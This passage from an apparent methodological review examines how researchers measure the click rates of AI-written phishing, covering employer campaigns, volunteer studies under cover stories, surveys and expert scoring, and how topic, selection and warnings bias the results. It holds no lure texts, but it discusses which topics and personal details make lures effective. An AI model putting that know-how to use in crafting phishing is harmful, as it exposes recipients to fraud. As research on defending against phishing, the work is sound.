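Among similar people, AI-written spear phishing therefore got about 1.8 times as many clicks as generic lures, an increase of 4.5 percentage points. The rest of the apparent effect, a factor of about 1.5, comes from the difference between the two sets of recipients. Counting messages sent instead of delivered gives a ratio of 1.9, so the choice of denominator matters much less here than the choice of recipients.

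The matched comparison is less precise because it depends on only 32 clicks. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.2 to 2.5, so an increase is very likely, but a tripling is not. The paper also says that an attacker could achieve a 2.74-fold increase "for users with public information", but its own data show a 1.8-fold increase for those users.

Splitting the matched comparison by the length of people's profiles gives a more surprising result:

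| Length of AI-written profile | Generic lures | AI-written spear phishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 5.5% (10 of 183) | 12.7% (136 of 1,073) | 2.3 |
| Medium | 6.6% (12 of 181) | 12.1% (128 of 1,062) | 1.8 |
| Long | 5.5% (10 of 183) | 6.3% (66 of 1,042) | 1.2 |

Personalisation made little difference for people with long profiles. The AI may have written worse emails when it had more material, as Czybik and colleagues also suspect. This seems more likely than well-known academics being more careful with email, because they clicked on generic lures about as often as everybody else. But there were so few clicks on the generic lures that the ratios in the table could easily be off by half.

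### How much depends on the topic

The lures at TU Braunschweig differed in topic as well as personalisation. The AI usually wrote about conferences, collaborations or seminars, while the generic lures concerned a password and a survey. Results from UC San Diego Health show how much topic can matter. Its 19,789 employees received simulated phishing about once a month, in an order that depended on random assignment. Ho and colleagues report the share of recipients who clicked on each of ten lures. The table shows six of them.

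| Subject of the lure | Click rate (share of recipients) |
|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.8% |
| Enrolment in staff benefits | 7.6% |
| Document to sign | 9.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 18.6% |
| Dress code | 27.7% |
| Holiday policy | 30.8% |

The holiday email got 17 times as many clicks as the password email. The two lures about staff benefits (enrolment and holidays) differed fourfold in clicks. A researcher who had assigned the holiday policy email to an AI and the Outlook password email to a human could have reported a very large advantage for AI even if the AI wrote no better than the human.

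Password lures also got few clicks in Braun and colleagues' data, where 3.3% of recipients clicked on emails claiming that an account had been compromised, compared with 12.5% for limited offers and events. The password reset email at TU Braunschweig may therefore have been a weak comparison, especially as staff had seen similar ones in training. Among people with public information, AI-written spear phishing got 2.1 times the click rate of the password email, but only 1.5 times that of the AI-written survey invitation. The confidence interval for the second ratio runs from just under 1 to 2.4, so that difference could be due to chance.

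The figure of 1.8 thus measures the combined effect of a topic, a sender and personal details that the AI chose for each recipient. This is sensible for testing whether an automated attack works better than an old template, since a criminal would get all these advantages together. To isolate the effect of personalisation, researchers would have to send some people an impersonal version of the same email, such as a conference invitation that doesn't mention the recipient's work.

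Because an email's topic matters, the employer's choice of which emails to approve can also affect the results. A company that allows emails about passwords but forbids emails about pay or holidays could make the measured danger several times lower without any change to the AI.

### Which organisations take part

Employers can refuse an entire campaign as well as individual lures. In 2023 IBM's security researchers compared a phishing email written by ChatGPT with one written by their own experienced social engineers. Three organisations agreed to take part, but two withdrew after reading both emails because they expected too many employees to fall for them. The researchers sent the emails to more than 800 employees of the third, a global healthcare company.

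The human-written email won by what IBM describes as the narrowest of margins, and employees reported the AI-written one as suspicious more often. The AI needed five minutes and five prompts, whereas IBM's team normally spends about 16 hours on a phishing email. But the AI's lure drew on concerns common across the healthcare industry, while the human team researched the company and wrote about its new staff wellness programme. The two emails therefore differed in how much information went into them as well as in who wrote them. The person who prompted the AI also had nearly ten years' experience of social engineering, so a novice might save less time.

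The withdrawals could have affected the comparison between AI and human as well as the overall click rate. Suppose the three organisations would have had these results:

| Organisation | AI-written | Human-written | Takes part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | 10% | Yes |
| B | 15% | 15% | No |
| C | 25% | 20% | No |
| Average of all three | 16% | 15% | |

In a hypothetical trial, the AI does slightly better on average, but the two organisations with the most to fear withdraw, and the published result is a narrow win for the human. Nobody knows what would have happened at the two organisations that left, and their managers may have been wrong about how their staff would react. Still, a comparison as close as IBM's could easily have gone the other way with different participants.

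Selection can also happen before anyone sees a lure, when companies decide whether to take part. Weinz and colleagues (2025) contacted various companies in Central Europe and reached agreement with three: a hospitality business with fewer than 250 employees, a financial company with about 1,500 and a manufacturer with more than 30,000. One of their lures was an email that an AI wrote using public information about the company. At the financial company, about 21% of the 589 recipients visited the linked page and about 10% submitted credentials, although staff had to take annual security training and pass an exam on it.

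Staff there reported 40% of all the simulated phishing emails, and the manufacturer's staff reported 21.5%. Other studies typically find reporting rates below 10%. Companies that let researchers in may have unusually alert employees, which would make their click rates lower than those of companies in general. Their click rates could also be higher, since a security manager who wants a bigger budget has a reason to welcome an alarming result.

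Czybik and colleagues summarise the click rates in the study by Weinz and colleagues as exceeding 30%, particularly in smaller companies. That summary needs some caution because the hospitality business received only about 20 emails for each of three kinds of lure, 60 in total, so a single click changes a lure's rate by about five percentage points. Weinz and colleagues also calculated their main measure as a share of emails opened, not sent.

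Studying more organisations helps, but it does not remove selection bias. Braun and colleagues' 36 organisations had all paid for phishing simulations, and most were in German-speaking countries. Recipients clicked on 8.9% of the messages delivered, but the rate varied widely between organisations, and Braun and colleagues conclude that results from a single organisation do not generalise. They are probably right, though their data can't show how much of the variation is due to the organisations rather than the emails, because no email went to all 36.

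Their figures also show how a few large employers can dominate an average. Emails tailored to the organisation got clicks from 10.5% of recipients and generic ones from 7.3%, a ratio of 1.4. If every campaign counts equally, the rates are 18.1% and 7.2%, a ratio of 2.5. A single campaign at one organisation appears to have supplied about 40% of the tailored emails. Neither ratio describes the average employer, because the first gives equal weight to each email and the second to each campaign.

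Researchers could make the selection easier to judge by publishing how many organisations they approached, how many refused and which lures each one rejected. They could also agree on rules with the employer before writing the lures, for example that no email may mention illness or redundancy. The employer would then check each email only against those rules and have less opportunity to withdraw because an email looked too convincing.

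### What a warning does to the results

Baillon and colleagues provide the best evidence on the effect of informing staff about phishing before a test. They divided the ministry's employees into four groups of about 2,700. One group received three emails with illustrated advice on phishing, the last one twelve days before the test. Another received an earlier simulated phishing email, with an explanation the same day. A third group received both, and a control group received neither. All four groups then received the test email, a lure about a full mailbox.

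About a third of the control group clicked and 22% gave a password. The advice lowered the click rate by 7 percentage points and the password rate by 6, and the earlier lure lowered them by 9 and 8. Getting both had little more effect than the earlier lure alone. Nobody checked whether the passwords were real.

Czybik and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that their briefing lowered click rates and that their results are therefore a lower bound. The comparison is reasonable but inexact, because the ministry's emails explained what phishing was but didn't say a test was coming, whereas TU Braunschweig announced its exercise and told people not to click. Its briefing may therefore have had a larger effect.

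BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several of the researchers work, also expects higher click rates in less controlled settings. The paper concludes that personalisation would have an even greater effect there, but this does not follow from higher click rates alone. Suppose the briefing at TU Braunschweig had the same effect as the advice at the ministry. If it reduced all clicking by about a fifth, the rates without it would have been about 13% for AI-written spear phishing and 7% for generic lures, and the ratio would still be 1.8. If it instead lowered both rates by 7 points, they would have been about 17% and 13% without it, and the ratio would fall to about 1.4.

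The ratio would be larger without a briefing only if warnings protect people better against personalised emails than against generic ones. The reverse seems at least as likely, because training material usually teaches people to recognise standard scams. Baillon and colleagues used the same final lure for everybody, so their results can't show which is true. A university could test this by briefing a random half of its staff and sending both kinds of lure to each half.

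Training pages have a similar effect to warnings when the same people receive several lures. *Phishing feedback* (Bender, Horn and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with about 11,000 employees of an American health company. Among people who fell for a first lure, 50% of those who saw no feedback page afterwards fell for another two weeks later, compared with 40% of those who saw one. At UC San Diego Health, training lowered click rates by an average of only 1.7 percentage points across all staff, partly because most people don't click on a given lure and so never see the page. Even that small effect could distort a study that sent everyone human-written lures first and AI-written ones later. Sending each person a single lure, as at TU Braunschweig, avoids the problem.

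Staff also warn each other. After the Dutch ministry's early lure, one of its divisions posted an online notice saying the email was fake, and people in the control group saw it too. Baillon and colleagues had tried to prevent this kind of leak by assigning whole work units of about 60 people to the same group. TU Braunschweig assigned people individually, so colleagues at neighbouring desks could get different lures. A warning about a personalised email helps others much less than a warning about a generic one they are also due to receive. Over two weeks this may have lowered the generic click rate and made personalisation look more persuasive than it was, although real attackers who personalise their emails would have the same advantage.

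### Whom and what these campaigns can represent

Organisational campaigns are best for comparing how one employer's staff respond to different approved lures. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, and staff respond at their desks with other work to do, much as they would in a real attack on that employer's accounts. The results are much less informative about a pensioner who gets a text message from a fake bank, since she has no security team or annual training, and no employer can authorise a test on her.

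Even among employees, click rates depend on the mix of people tested. At the Dutch ministry, where the average age was 47, staff over 45 were about 15 percentage points more likely to click than those aged 25 or under, after Baillon and colleagues adjusted for other differences. A technology company with a much younger workforce might have a lower click rate for the same lure without being any better at security.

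A click rate for one email also understates what a persistent attacker could achieve. At UC San Diego Health, about 13% of recipients fell for the average lure, but 56% of staff clicked at least once over the eight months. The figure would have been roughly 65% if everyone had been equally likely to click, so the clicks came from a wide range of staff rather than a small careless group. The cumulative rate matters for AI because AI makes it easy to try eight different stories on everyone instead of one.

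None of these campaigns measured how much AI helps novices with phishing. Security researchers or professional social engineers operated the AI, and the human-written lures came from experts or existing templates. An employer has little reason to let inexperienced strangers write phishing emails to its staff, but without novices a campaign can compare only the finished lures.

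## Volunteers who agree to receive messages under a cover story

Researchers who can't find an employer willing to authorise a phishing campaign can recruit volunteers instead. The volunteers agree to receive emails, but the researchers don't tell them that some imitate phishing or that a server records who clicks. This is partial consent, and an ethics board can approve it without fully waiving informed consent. It lets researchers reach people no employer could enrol, such as pensioners, and lets people refuse before any simulated phishing email is sent.

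Distler (2023), in *The Influence of Context on Response to Spear-Phishing Attacks*, used a cover story that did not mention email. She told 14 employees of a European university that she wanted to understand how people use technology at work, set up a webcam in each office and left them to work as usual. After 55 minutes, each got an email that seemed to come from a professor they worked with, asking them to check a website. Five minutes later she came back for an interview, in which she explained the deception and asked whether they still wanted to take part. All 14 did, and none had guessed what the study was about.

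Four of the 14 had clicked. With so few people, the true rate could be between about 12% and 55%, and Distler does not present her result as an estimate for people in general. Her study is more useful as a model of how to treat participants. She asked five professors for permission to use their names, and all agreed, so none of them discovered that researchers had sent emails in their name, as the Indiana students did. She also asked participants to renew their consent afterwards, which gave them a chance to withdraw, although refusing may be awkward when the researcher is in their office.

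### The experiment with university volunteers

Heiding and colleagues published their experiment in February 2026 but ran it with AI models from 2024. They recruited 101 people through university mailing lists and flyers on and around campuses, offering each a $5 gift card or a donation to charity. On the sign-up form, the researchers asked for people's affiliation and field of work, and said they would use the answers to send targeted marketing emails. The form did not mention phishing, false sender addresses or the recording of clicks. The university's ethics board agreed that this deception was necessary.

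The researchers then divided the volunteers at random into four groups. The control group got a generic lure about a research workshop that charged a fee. The second group got a lure that the researchers wrote using published advice on persuasion. For the third group, an AI system searched the web for information about each volunteer, wrote a profile and composed an individual email from it. The fourth group got emails from the same system, but two of the researchers could correct them first. They changed the text of 48% of these emails, usually by a few words, and the background research for 8%.

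The counts in the table are the ones that fit the paper's percentages and its total of 101 people.

| Lure | Clicked | Click rate (share of people sent a lure) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4–29% |
| Written by human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35–72% |
| Written by AI | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35–71% |
| Written by AI with human help | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37–73% |

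The link in every email led to a survey about the study, which asked people why they had clicked. Those who did not click got the same questions about a week later. Everybody received a full explanation at the end, and nobody complained.

### Why equal click rates do not establish equal skill

The AI-written lures clearly did better than the generic one, by 42 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 17 to 61). Even the low end of that interval would be a large effect.

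The evidence comparing the AI with human experts is much weaker. Heiding and colleagues conclude that the two performed on par, but the interval for the difference extends about 26 points in each direction, so the data are compatible with the AI doing much worse or much better than the experts. The researchers had calculated that they needed 100 to 125 people to detect a large effect, which is reasonable for comparing spear phishing with spam. Narrowing the interval between AI and experts to 10 points in each direction would take about 190 people in each group.

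The human experts also had a different task from the AI. They wrote a single invitation to join interdisciplinary research projects and sent it to everyone in their group, whereas the AI could refer to a volunteer's own papers or interests. The experts' email therefore barely counts as spear phishing. Two of the researchers did research four people and write emails for them by hand, which took about 34 minutes each, but they did this to measure the time. The experiment cannot show how well experts would have done if they had written to each volunteer individually. It may also overstate how well experts do, since one text suited 24 people only because they all had links to universities.

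A formatting mistake makes the experts' result even harder to interpret. In 11 of the 24 human-written emails, the link covered the rest of the message instead of a few words. Eight of those 11 people clicked, compared with 5 of the 13 (38%) who got the email as intended. A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in eight, so the mistake may have made no difference. If it did increase clicks, perhaps because a large link is hard to miss, the intended email was less effective than the AI's.

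Some volunteers may never have seen their lure. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) report in an earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, that only 60 of the 101 volunteers were active, meaning they clicked or claimed their reward within a week. They suggest that the true click rates may be higher because some people rarely check their email. But removing the inactive people would bias the click rates upwards, because everyone who clicked counts as active, while anyone who read the lure, distrusted it and forgot to claim the $5 reward would be excluded.

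This problem was large in the team's previous experiment. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models*, Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2024) sent 112 volunteers a fake offer of a Starbucks gift card in 2023, under the same cover story. Only 77 were active. The click rate for emails written by GPT-4 with human guidance was 43% among all recipients and 81% among active ones. Researchers could avoid choosing between these rates by sending a harmless message before the experiment and keeping only the volunteers who answer it.

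### Older volunteers in California

In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) used partial consent to study a group that fraudsters often target. Working with the news agency Reuters, they recruited 108 people through a large seniors' community in southern California and a seniors' computer club in northern California. The volunteers were unpaid and agreed to receive several emails in "a behavioral study on emails". Harvard's ethics board approved the project.

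Reporters picked the nine emails that seemed most likely to deceive from dozens written by five chatbots. Each volunteer received one to three of them. Anyone who clicked went straight to a page explaining the study. Twelve people clicked, or 11% of the volunteers (95% confidence interval 6–18%).

The researchers sent 268 emails, so the click rate per message was 4.5%. That is slightly lower than the figure from the security company Proofpoint, whose clients' employees fell for 5.8% of simulated phishing emails. Reuters compares Proofpoint's figure with the 11% instead, but the 11% is a share of the older volunteers, not of the messages sent.

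The study sent no human-written or generic lures for comparison, so it can't measure how much AI adds to a lure's effectiveness. One 85-year-old participant clicked on an AI-written offer of discounts for seniors and later told Reuters that he didn't really need a discount. He might have clicked on the same offer if a fraudster had written it without AI.

The study also doesn't show which chatbot writes the most effective emails. Emails by Meta's chatbot drew 8 of the 12 clicks, while the 33 written by ChatGPT drew none. But if ChatGPT's emails had been as effective as the average, 33 of them would still have drawn no clicks about one time in five. The reporters may also have picked stronger emails from one chatbot than from another. Reuters says the study was not designed for this comparison.

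The 12 clicks came from 12 different people. Somebody who clicked on the first email learned what the study was about and had little reason to click again. Members of the same computer club could also have warned each other. Both effects would lower the click rate per message. Sending each volunteer only one email would have kept what they learned from a first click from affecting later results.

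### Why volunteers may click more or less than other people

A volunteer who expects emails from a study may trust them because she knows that a university is behind them. She may assume that nothing in them can hurt her, or that opening them is what she agreed to do. In the 2023 experiment, the researchers had promised volunteers a $5 gift card, and the lure offered a $25 one. The researchers also included a footer saying that the email came from the research study, not from Starbucks, so anyone who read it had a good reason to click that a victim of a real scam would not have.

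Curiosity could also raise click rates. Distler notes the criticism that employees who know about workplace simulations may click to find out more. In the survey by Schwab and colleagues, people who imagined they had consented to a simulation were not significantly more or less likely to say they would click on a link they knew was simulated. This is mildly reassuring, but the survey measured what people say they would do at work.

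Recruitment probably matters more than curiosity. People who joined through a mailing list had already responded to an email from researchers offering a small reward. The human-written lure then invited them to apply for a research project, as does the one AI-written example the paper prints. Some volunteers were looking for such a project, including one who said they were job hunting and had a background in biomechanics. Students who never answer such emails were less likely to be in the sample, and they would presumably have clicked less.

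Caution, by contrast, lowers clicks. Heiding and Lermen think their volunteers may have been more careful than usual because they knew they were in a study on emails and got several messages within a few days. A cover story leaves out the word "phishing", so it should alert people less than the briefing in the role-play experiment by Parsons and colleagues, but an older person who hears "a study on emails" may well think of scams. The marketing cover story could also lower clicks because many people ignore marketing.

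Random assignment would keep the ranking of lures fair if these influences affected every lure equally, but they may not. Heiding and colleagues told people to expect emails based on the information they had supplied, and an email that mentions a volunteer's field fits that description better than a generic one does. Suppose that outside any study, 30% of people would click on a personalised lure and 10% on a generic one. In the study, suppose 40% of volunteers assume the personalised lure is one of the study's emails, only 5% assume this of the generic lure, and 80% of those who assume it click. The measured click rates would then be 50% and 13.5%, a gap of 36.5 points instead of the true 20, and would look much like the published results.

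These numbers are invented, and the published answers don't show whether anything like this happened. In those answers, about 40% of respondents in the two AI groups said personalisation made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group and none in the control group. A volunteer could give that answer because the email seemed to come from a stranger who knew her work, or because it matched what the study had promised. The researchers sorted the answers into ten categories, with none for people who thought the email was part of the study. Researchers need only one question to ask participants directly whether they suspected the study's purpose, as Distler did.

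### Why 54% and 10% do not compare two models

Much of the gap between these volunteers' 54% and the 10% among staff at TU Braunschweig must come from something other than the stronger commercial models used to write to the volunteers. Human-written lures also got clicks from 54% of the volunteers and 24% of the staff, a ratio of about 2.2. Generic lures got about three times as many clicks from the volunteers as from the staff.

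The volunteers expected emails from researchers, while the university had warned its staff about an exercise. Many volunteers were students, who find an invitation to join a project more attractive than an administrator does. The models may also account for part of the difference, but neither study varied only the model.

Comparing click rates between studies can give a misleading picture of AI's phishing ability. The older volunteers received emails from chatbots available in 2025, and the click rate was 4.5% of messages sent. The sharp drop within a year came from a change in study design, not from AI becoming worse at phishing. The emails to older people were templates without individual research, and the recipients were not looking for research posts.

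Heiding and colleagues compare their results with those of 2023, when GPT-4's emails got clicks from 30% to 44% of volunteers, and see rapid progress. Some progress is very likely, because the later emails needed much less correction. But the click rate for human-written lures fell over the same period, from at least 69% to 54%, and the experts had presumably not become less skilled. The 2023 emails offered a coffee voucher and the later ones a research post, so the click rates are not directly comparable.

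The level of the click rate matters when researchers use it to estimate what attackers can earn. Heiding and colleagues assume that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment, a figure they took from legitimate marketing because they found no credible one for phishing. They also assume a payoff of $136, a cost of five cents per email and one minute of the attacker's time. At a click rate of 54%, they calculate a profit of about $66 an hour after subtracting what the attacker could have earned at an average American wage. At 10%, the result is a loss of about $18 an hour. For an attacker whose alternative is the average wage worldwide, the same drop in click rate cuts the hourly profit from $98 to about $14. AI phishing could still be profitable, but how profitable depends heavily on whether volunteers click like other people.

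### A design that would separate the effects

A university that already sends its staff simulated phishing could resolve most of this. It would recruit staff volunteers and randomly tell half that the study concerns emails and half that it concerns technology at work, as Distler did. Both halves would get the same lures at the same time. Any difference in click rates would then be due to expecting emails, because both halves would contain the same kind of people.

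The university would send the same lures, as part of its ordinary training, to staff who had not signed up. Comparing their click rate with that of the volunteers who had heard nothing about emails would show roughly how much more readily volunteers click. Testing these staff needs the employer's authority, and probably a waiver of consent if researchers design the lures.

Within each group, researchers would also randomly assign each recipient a lure written by one of two AI models or by a human expert. All three writers would receive the same recipient profile and topic, so a difference between the two models' click rates would reflect the models themselves. Comparison with an impersonal version of the same email, which the TU Braunschweig study lacked, would show how personalisation affects click rates.

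After the last lure, the researchers would ask everyone whether they had thought the email came from the study. The answers would be imperfect, since people who feel foolish may claim they knew all along. The researchers would therefore be safer relying on the random assignment of cover stories and using the answers to help explain the result.

The obstacle is the number of volunteers needed even to test whether a cover story about emails widens the gap in click rates between AI-written and generic lures. If about 30% of people click overall, detecting a widening of 15 percentage points would take roughly 290 volunteers in each of four groups, or almost 1,200 in all. That is more than ten times as many as took part in either the university experiment or the one with older people.

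## Ratings, stated intentions and simulated targets

A cover story still deceives volunteers. Researchers can avoid deception by openly showing people lures and asking for their opinion, by having experts score the lures, or by having people or AI models play the recipient. These methods are inexpensive, and they allow researchers to test lures that no ethics board would let them send. They are useful for comparing AI with human writers only if they rank lures in the same order as the behaviour of real recipients would.

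### Ratings by strangers

Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues studied how people perceive the lures that their AI models wrote from Instagram posts. They recruited 70 Americans online and randomly divided them into two groups. Each person in one group read three of the AI-written lures, while each person in the other read three real phishing emails from an industry database of reported attacks. Everyone also read two harmless emails from the Enron archive. Participants rated how suspicious each of their five emails seemed, from 1 to 5.

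| Average suspicion (1–5) | Group shown AI-written lures | Group shown real phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails | 2.75 | 4.44 |
| Harmless emails | 3.11 | 2.83 |
| Difference | −0.36 | 1.61 |

People easily recognised the real phishing emails but found the AI-written ones slightly less suspicious than genuine business emails. The gap between 2.75 and 4.44 is far too large to be due to chance.

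It is less clear that AI writing caused the gap. The real phishing emails came from a database of reports, which leaves out lures that fooled everybody. The AI also had up to 20 posts about each target, whereas AI judges rated only 8.6% of the real emails as personalised. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues attribute most of the advantage to the social media context rather than fluent writing. A human fraudster who had read the same posts might have done as well.

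The raters also did not know the senders or recipients. An Enron employee would have recognised a colleague's name and the project under discussion, but the same email may look odd to an outsider twenty years later. Strangers also miss false personal details in the lures. Their ratings therefore make genuine emails look less convincing, and spear phishing more convincing, than the real recipients would find them.

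The researchers showed the emails as screenshots with links and personal identifiers removed. This protected people but took away evidence that readers normally use. Participants also had to judge qualities such as emotional manipulation and the sender's credibility before rating how suspicious an email seemed, which probably made them read more critically than they would at work.

### What people say they would do

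Researchers can write lures for each participant, so that nobody has to judge an email written for a stranger. *Engineered Persuasion* did this with 180 working adults in the United States. Participants gave their employer, job title, responsibilities, a colleague's first name and a shared project, and GPT-4o used these details to write eight emails for each of them during the survey. The researchers told participants that every message was simulated phishing, because sending such emails to real workplaces would have meant deceiving people with their own colleagues' names.

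The emails used four levels of detail, from the employer's name alone to the colleague and project. Participants rated how convincing each email was and chose whether to open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

| Information given to the AI | Convincing (0–100) | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Plus name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Plus responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
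| Plus colleague and project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

The share of people who said they would open the link was clearly higher only for the most detailed emails. Reporting fell as personalisation increased, from about 25% of all responses at the lowest level to about 16% at the highest. That could matter to an organisation that relies on early reports.

These percentages don't predict clicks. Someone who knows that a message is phishing has no reason to open its link, so participants who chose that option must have been imagining that they didn't know. People may be bad at imagining this, or may prefer answers that make them look careful. Survey participants also read every email, whereas only about half of the university employees studied by Bethany and colleagues opened theirs. The nearest real equivalent to a stated intention is therefore the click rate among people who opened the message, which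 was 22.9% in that exercise.

The comparison between levels is more reliable than the percentages, since the same people judged all four. But it measures only the value of accurate details, because participants typed in the facts themselves. A fraudster would have to find those facts and would sometimes get them wrong. The survey also included no human-written lures, so it can't show whether AI uses such details better than a person would.

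The study's greatest advantage over a live experiment is that participants could explain their choices. About a third of their comments on personalisation described it as a reason for suspicion. For example, one person received an email about lesson plans but doesn't write any. Of 62 comments about the communication channel, 58 were negative, often because the participant would have expected a call or a message on Microsoft Teams. A server log can record that somebody didn't click, but not that they would have clicked if the message had come by text.

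### Are the reported clicks real?

Two of the same researchers led an earlier comparison at Brigham Young University in Utah. *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2024) compared text messages written by GPT-4 with messages written by students who had received some instruction in phishing. The researchers published a revised version in August 2026, and news outlets reported the results as evidence that AI scams get more clicks. KSL, a Utah broadcaster, reported that AI messages fooled people about 28% of the time, compared with 21% for human-written ones. Libero's Italian article *Perché il phishing scritto dall'IA è più pericoloso* repeated the figures.

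In the study, 25 people each received 12 messages printed on paper, six written by the AI and six by students. They ranked the messages by how likely each was to make them click, then marked the point above which they would intend to click. They placed 28.0% of the AI's messages and 21.3% of the students' above the mark. The figures in the press therefore describe stated intentions, not actual clicks.

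The difference could also be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9 percentage points in the students' favour to 16.3 in the AI's favour, and Francia and colleagues conclude that the study establishes neither that the AI was better nor that the two were equal. They estimate that detecting a gap of this size would take about 100 people.

KSL reports that AI "matched or outperformed" humans in 80% of cases, but the correct figure from the paper's person-by-person comparison is 72%. The AI did better for 12 of the 25 people, the students did better for seven, and six were ties, so the AI matched or beat the students for 18. Counting ties the same way, the students matched or beat the AI for 13 people, or 52%.

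KSL also reports that messages mentioning a coworker are 2.3 times more likely to get a click than messages from a generic organisation. The number appears to come from *Engineered Persuasion*, where people said they would open the link in 47.3% of messages that mentioned a coworker and 31.0% of those from a department or organisation, a ratio of 1.5. The 2.3 matches an odds ratio for a different comparison, between the most and least personalised emails. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an odds ratio is larger than the ratio of percentages when the outcome is common.

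Francia and colleagues' experiment also had a flaw that probably favoured the AI. Most of the students (71%) wrote a placeholder instead of a web address, and the researchers replaced each placeholder with a shortened link. Only one of the AI's messages needed this change. Ten of the 25 participants said that shortened links worried them. An attacker would have supplied a real link, so part of the AI's small lead may be due to the links the researchers added.

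The researchers also rejected about a third of the students' messages as incomplete or unusable before choosing which to show, and they describe no similar check on the AI's messages. This presumably raised the students' average, which put the AI at a disadvantage. The rejected messages matter for measuring what AI adds, because an unskilled fraudster's failures are part of how he performs without help.

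Researchers, like journalists, can describe questionnaire answers as if they were real attacks. *Predicting User Susceptibility to Phishing Based on Multidimensional Features* reports that 609 of 1,105 volunteers (55%) "were successfully attacked", but the researchers had used a questionnaire to find out whether people would click on fake links. A reader who compared that figure with click rates from real inboxes would wrongly conclude that these volunteers were exceptionally gullible.

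### How looking for phishing changes the task

Many laboratory studies show people a mixture of phishing and genuine emails and ask them to sort the two. *It's the deceiver and the receiver* used 20 of each, and *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load* used 45 of each. Phishing makes up a smaller share of real inboxes, and people who expect many phishing emails will sensibly suspect more of what they see.

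Signal detection theory separates that extra suspicion from real skill. The hit rate is the share of phishing emails that a person identifies as phishing, and the false-alarm rate is the share of genuine emails that she wrongly identifies as phishing. Her ability to tell them apart is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. For example, z is 0 for 50%, 1 for 84% and −1 for 16%. A d′ of zero means that she is guessing.

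Suppose a woman identifies 50% of clumsy lures at work and wrongly suspects 2.3% of genuine emails. Her d′ is 0 − (−2) = 2. In a laboratory, told to look for phishing, she identifies 84% of the lures but suspects 16% of genuine emails. Her d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2 again. She now needs less evidence to call an email suspicious, but she is no better at telling phishing from genuine emails. A study that reported only her hit rate would show a large improvement.

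She could not work this way every day. If 10 of her next 1,000 emails were phishing, she would catch about eight and wrongly suspect 158 genuine ones.

The change also affects comparisons between lures. Suppose she finds AI-written lures harder to distinguish from genuine mail, with a d′ of 1 instead of 2.

| | At work | Told to look for phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine emails wrongly suspected | 2.3% | 16% |
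| Clumsy lures missed | 50% | 16% |
| AI-written lures missed | 84% | 50% |
| AI-written misses ÷ clumsy misses | 1.7 | 3.2 |

The AI's advantage seems almost twice as large in the laboratory when expressed as a ratio, although the lures and her skill are the same. The difference in percentage points stays the same in this example but could grow or shrink with other numbers. Real warnings may also improve skill, as they did in the role-play experiment by Parsons and colleagues.

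Researchers can measure false alarms only if they include genuine messages, which neither Brigham Young study did. *Engineered Persuasion* explains that real workplace emails would have raised privacy problems and that invented ones might not have resembled normal communication. Without genuine messages, a high score could mean either that a lure is especially good or that the participant finds most emails convincing. Comparing one person's ratings of several lures largely avoids this problem, but it can't show how a lure compares with ordinary mail.

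### Expert scores and the Phish Scale

Experts can score lures without recruiting any recipients. The best-known method is the Phish Scale, which NIST developed to help organisations interpret their click rates. A low click rate may mean that staff are alert or that the lures were obvious, and the scale is meant to distinguish these cases.

Raters record the cues that might give an email away, such as spelling mistakes, odd formatting or a suspicious link. They also judge its premise alignment, which is how well its story fits what the recipients normally do at work. An email is harder to detect when it has fewer cues and its story fits more closely.

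Rozema and Davis tested the scale at the financial technology company where they studied training. Two members of the company's security staff independently rated each of 19 templates, and a third helped settle disagreements. The researchers then randomly assigned one template to each of 12,511 employees. The click rate was 7.0% for easy lures and 15.0% for hard ones.

This is good evidence that the scale measures something real, because the outcome was behaviour in ordinary inboxes. But difficulty accounted for only 0.7% of the differences between employees in whether they clicked, which Rozema and Davis attribute partly to how rarely anybody clicks. Although the test involved many employees, it used only 19 templates, so a few unusual emails could have influenced the averages.

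A scale can predict average click rates correctly and still rank two lures in the wrong order. Suppose three lures rated hard get click rates of 18%, 18% and 9%, while three rated easy get 10%, 6% and 5%. The averages are 15% and 7%, just as in the real test. If AI wrote the hard lure that got 9% and a person wrote the easy one that got 10%, the scale would rank the AI's lure as more dangerous even though fewer people clicked on it.

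Results from hospitals show how much click rates can overlap between categories of phishing email. *Assessment of Employee Susceptibility to Phishing Attacks at US Health Care Institutions* covers 95 simulated campaigns with almost three million emails. The median click rate, as a share of messages sent, was 18.6% for campaigns about computer systems and 12.2% for campaigns about office matters. Yet a quarter of the office campaigns reached at least 20.7%, which is above the median for computer systems.

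Raters' errors may not be random when AI writes the lures. AI rarely misspells words, so raters will find fewer cues and judge its lures harder to detect. If busy employees hardly notice spelling, those ratings overstate how much AI improves a lure. But AI also makes mistakes that raters can miss. Two participants in Francia and colleagues' study rejected messages that mentioned nonexistent coworkers. An outside expert would have counted the invented coworker as a good personal detail. Security staff at the recipient's company might catch that error but could miss one about the recipient's hobbies.

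An employer could test the scale for this purpose by sending randomly chosen staff AI-written and human-written lures with the same Phish Scale rating. If the AI-written lures consistently got more or fewer clicks, the scale would be biased for comparing AI with human writers. Rozema and Davis's experiment was about training and difficulty, and did not make this comparison.

### People who play the target

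In a role-play study, participants handle the inbox of an invented person and decide what to do with each message. The researcher controls everything in the inbox, including the genuine emails, and participants don't risk their own passwords or money. Some studies also have people play the attacker. *Engineered Persuasion* describes one called SpearSim, in which participants wrote lures using either a little or a lot of information about their targets. Those with more information deceived more recipients.

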